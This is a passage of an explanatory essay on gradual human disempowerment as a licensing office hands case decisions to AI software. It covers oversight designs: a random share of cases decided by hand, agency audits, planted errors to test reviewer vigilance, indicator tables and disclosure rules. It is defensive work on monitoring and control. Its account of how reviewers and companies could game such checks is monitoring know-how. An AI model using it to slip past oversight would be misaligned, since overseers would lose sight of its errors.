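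The licensing office could combine these ideas by sending one case in twelve, chosen at random, to caseworkers who never see the software's answer. The office handles 30,000 cases a year, so these caseworkers would decide 2,500. If each decides 250 a year, the office needs ten of them. At €50,000 each, they would cost €500,000 a year, or about €17 for every case the office handles. Deciding all the cases by hand would cost €200 per case.

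For that money, the office would keep ten people who could train others, enough to build up to the 120 caseworkers it needs in four and a half years. The director could also check the software independently by comparing its decisions with her caseworkers' on the same 2,500 files. The caseworkers would sometimes be wrong when the software was right, so some applicants would get a worse decision because of the safeguard.

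### Limiting how much AI takes over

Kulveit and colleagues suggest stronger limits. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' right to own assets, and tax income from AI to pay for human participation in important sectors. The tax could fund the ten caseworkers. A rule against AI ownership would keep the legal claim to profits with people.

They see such limits mainly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. On the invented figures above, an office required to decide every case by hand would save €200 a case by cheating, while one required to decide a twelfth of its cases by hand would save about €17 a case on average. A modest rule could therefore preserve more skill than a strict one, if companies follow the modest rule and evade the strict one.

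A country could adopt that rule for care homes on its own, since they can't move their residents abroad to get a quicker licence. It would have more trouble with software companies or banks, which can move some of their work to places without the rule. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think these measures need international coordination. They fear that countries that refuse to hold back might become the most powerful and also leave their people with the least influence.

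Kulveit and colleagues also propose faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems whose work people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Most of these could start in one country, and might help citizens influence decisions rather than just approve them. But faster votes give people less time to think, and AI systems that people can understand may be less capable than competing ones. They also call for research into how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working for human interests, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

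### What to measure, and who has the numbers

Developers test new models for abilities such as hacking, but Boudreaux says they have no way to assess what happens to human decision-making when an organisation starts using one. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to do this. An audit wouldn't protect anyone by itself, but a government could refuse to buy a system that failed one. Because the effect depends on where people use a model, auditors would need to test it both before release and in offices like the director's.

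Inside an office, a falling override rate could mean either better software or less careful reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which can separate the two explanations. Let $e$ be the share of the software's drafts that are wrong and $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject a correct draft, the override rate is

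$$r = e\,c$$

and the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

$$e(1-c) = r\,\frac{1-c}{c}$$

Two offices can override the same share of drafts and miss very different numbers of errors. Suppose caseworkers in each office override 2 per cent of 30,000 drafts a year, correcting a real error each time. If one office catches 90 of 100 errors planted as a test, about 67 real errors a year get through. If the other catches only 20, the figure is 2,400.

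The method works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, so somebody has to know what the software is likely to get wrong. The office must also withdraw any planted draft that a caseworker approves. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to punish people. Caseworkers might also learn to game the measure, for example by leaving files open without reading them if the director judges them by the time they spend on each file.

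Several indicators together would be harder to misread:

| Indicator | Warning sign | How it can mislead | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | It falls and reviewers miss planted errors | It also falls when software improves | The office and its supplier |
| Time per decision | It stays the same as cases get harder | An open file isn't a careful review | The office and its supplier |
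| Scope of delegated authority | Software begins to write rules, choose staff or draw up shortlists | Written limits may differ from practice | The office |
| Drills without AI | Backlogs or mistakes grow from one drill to the next | Staff can prepare for a drill they expect | The office, if it runs any |
| Layoff notices that cite AI | They spread to more kinds of expert | They miss jobs that end when someone retires | The state, where the law requires notices |

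From January 2027, California will require employers to say when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, and which jobs and tasks it replaces. The state will publish summaries. But the requirement covers only layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days, along with certain closures and relocations. An office that loses four caseworkers a year and doesn't replace them would never have to send a notice.

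Drills are the most direct test and also the most disruptive. If the licensing office switched its software off for a week, about 577 applications would arrive and its ten caseworkers could decide about 48, leaving more than 500 applicants waiting. The office could try a single district first, but it would learn less about how it would cope with a complete failure.

The Stimson Center proposes that federal agencies publish lists of the AI they use in decisions, with the criteria, known limitations and ways to appeal. That would show outsiders where agencies use AI, but not how carefully anyone checks its output. Suppliers may know more, because a company that serves a hundred licensing offices could see review times falling in all of them at once. It has little reason to publish this, since customers who no longer do the work themselves are less able to stop using its product. A law could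 require suppliers to give a regulator the totals for each office without naming individual caseworkers.
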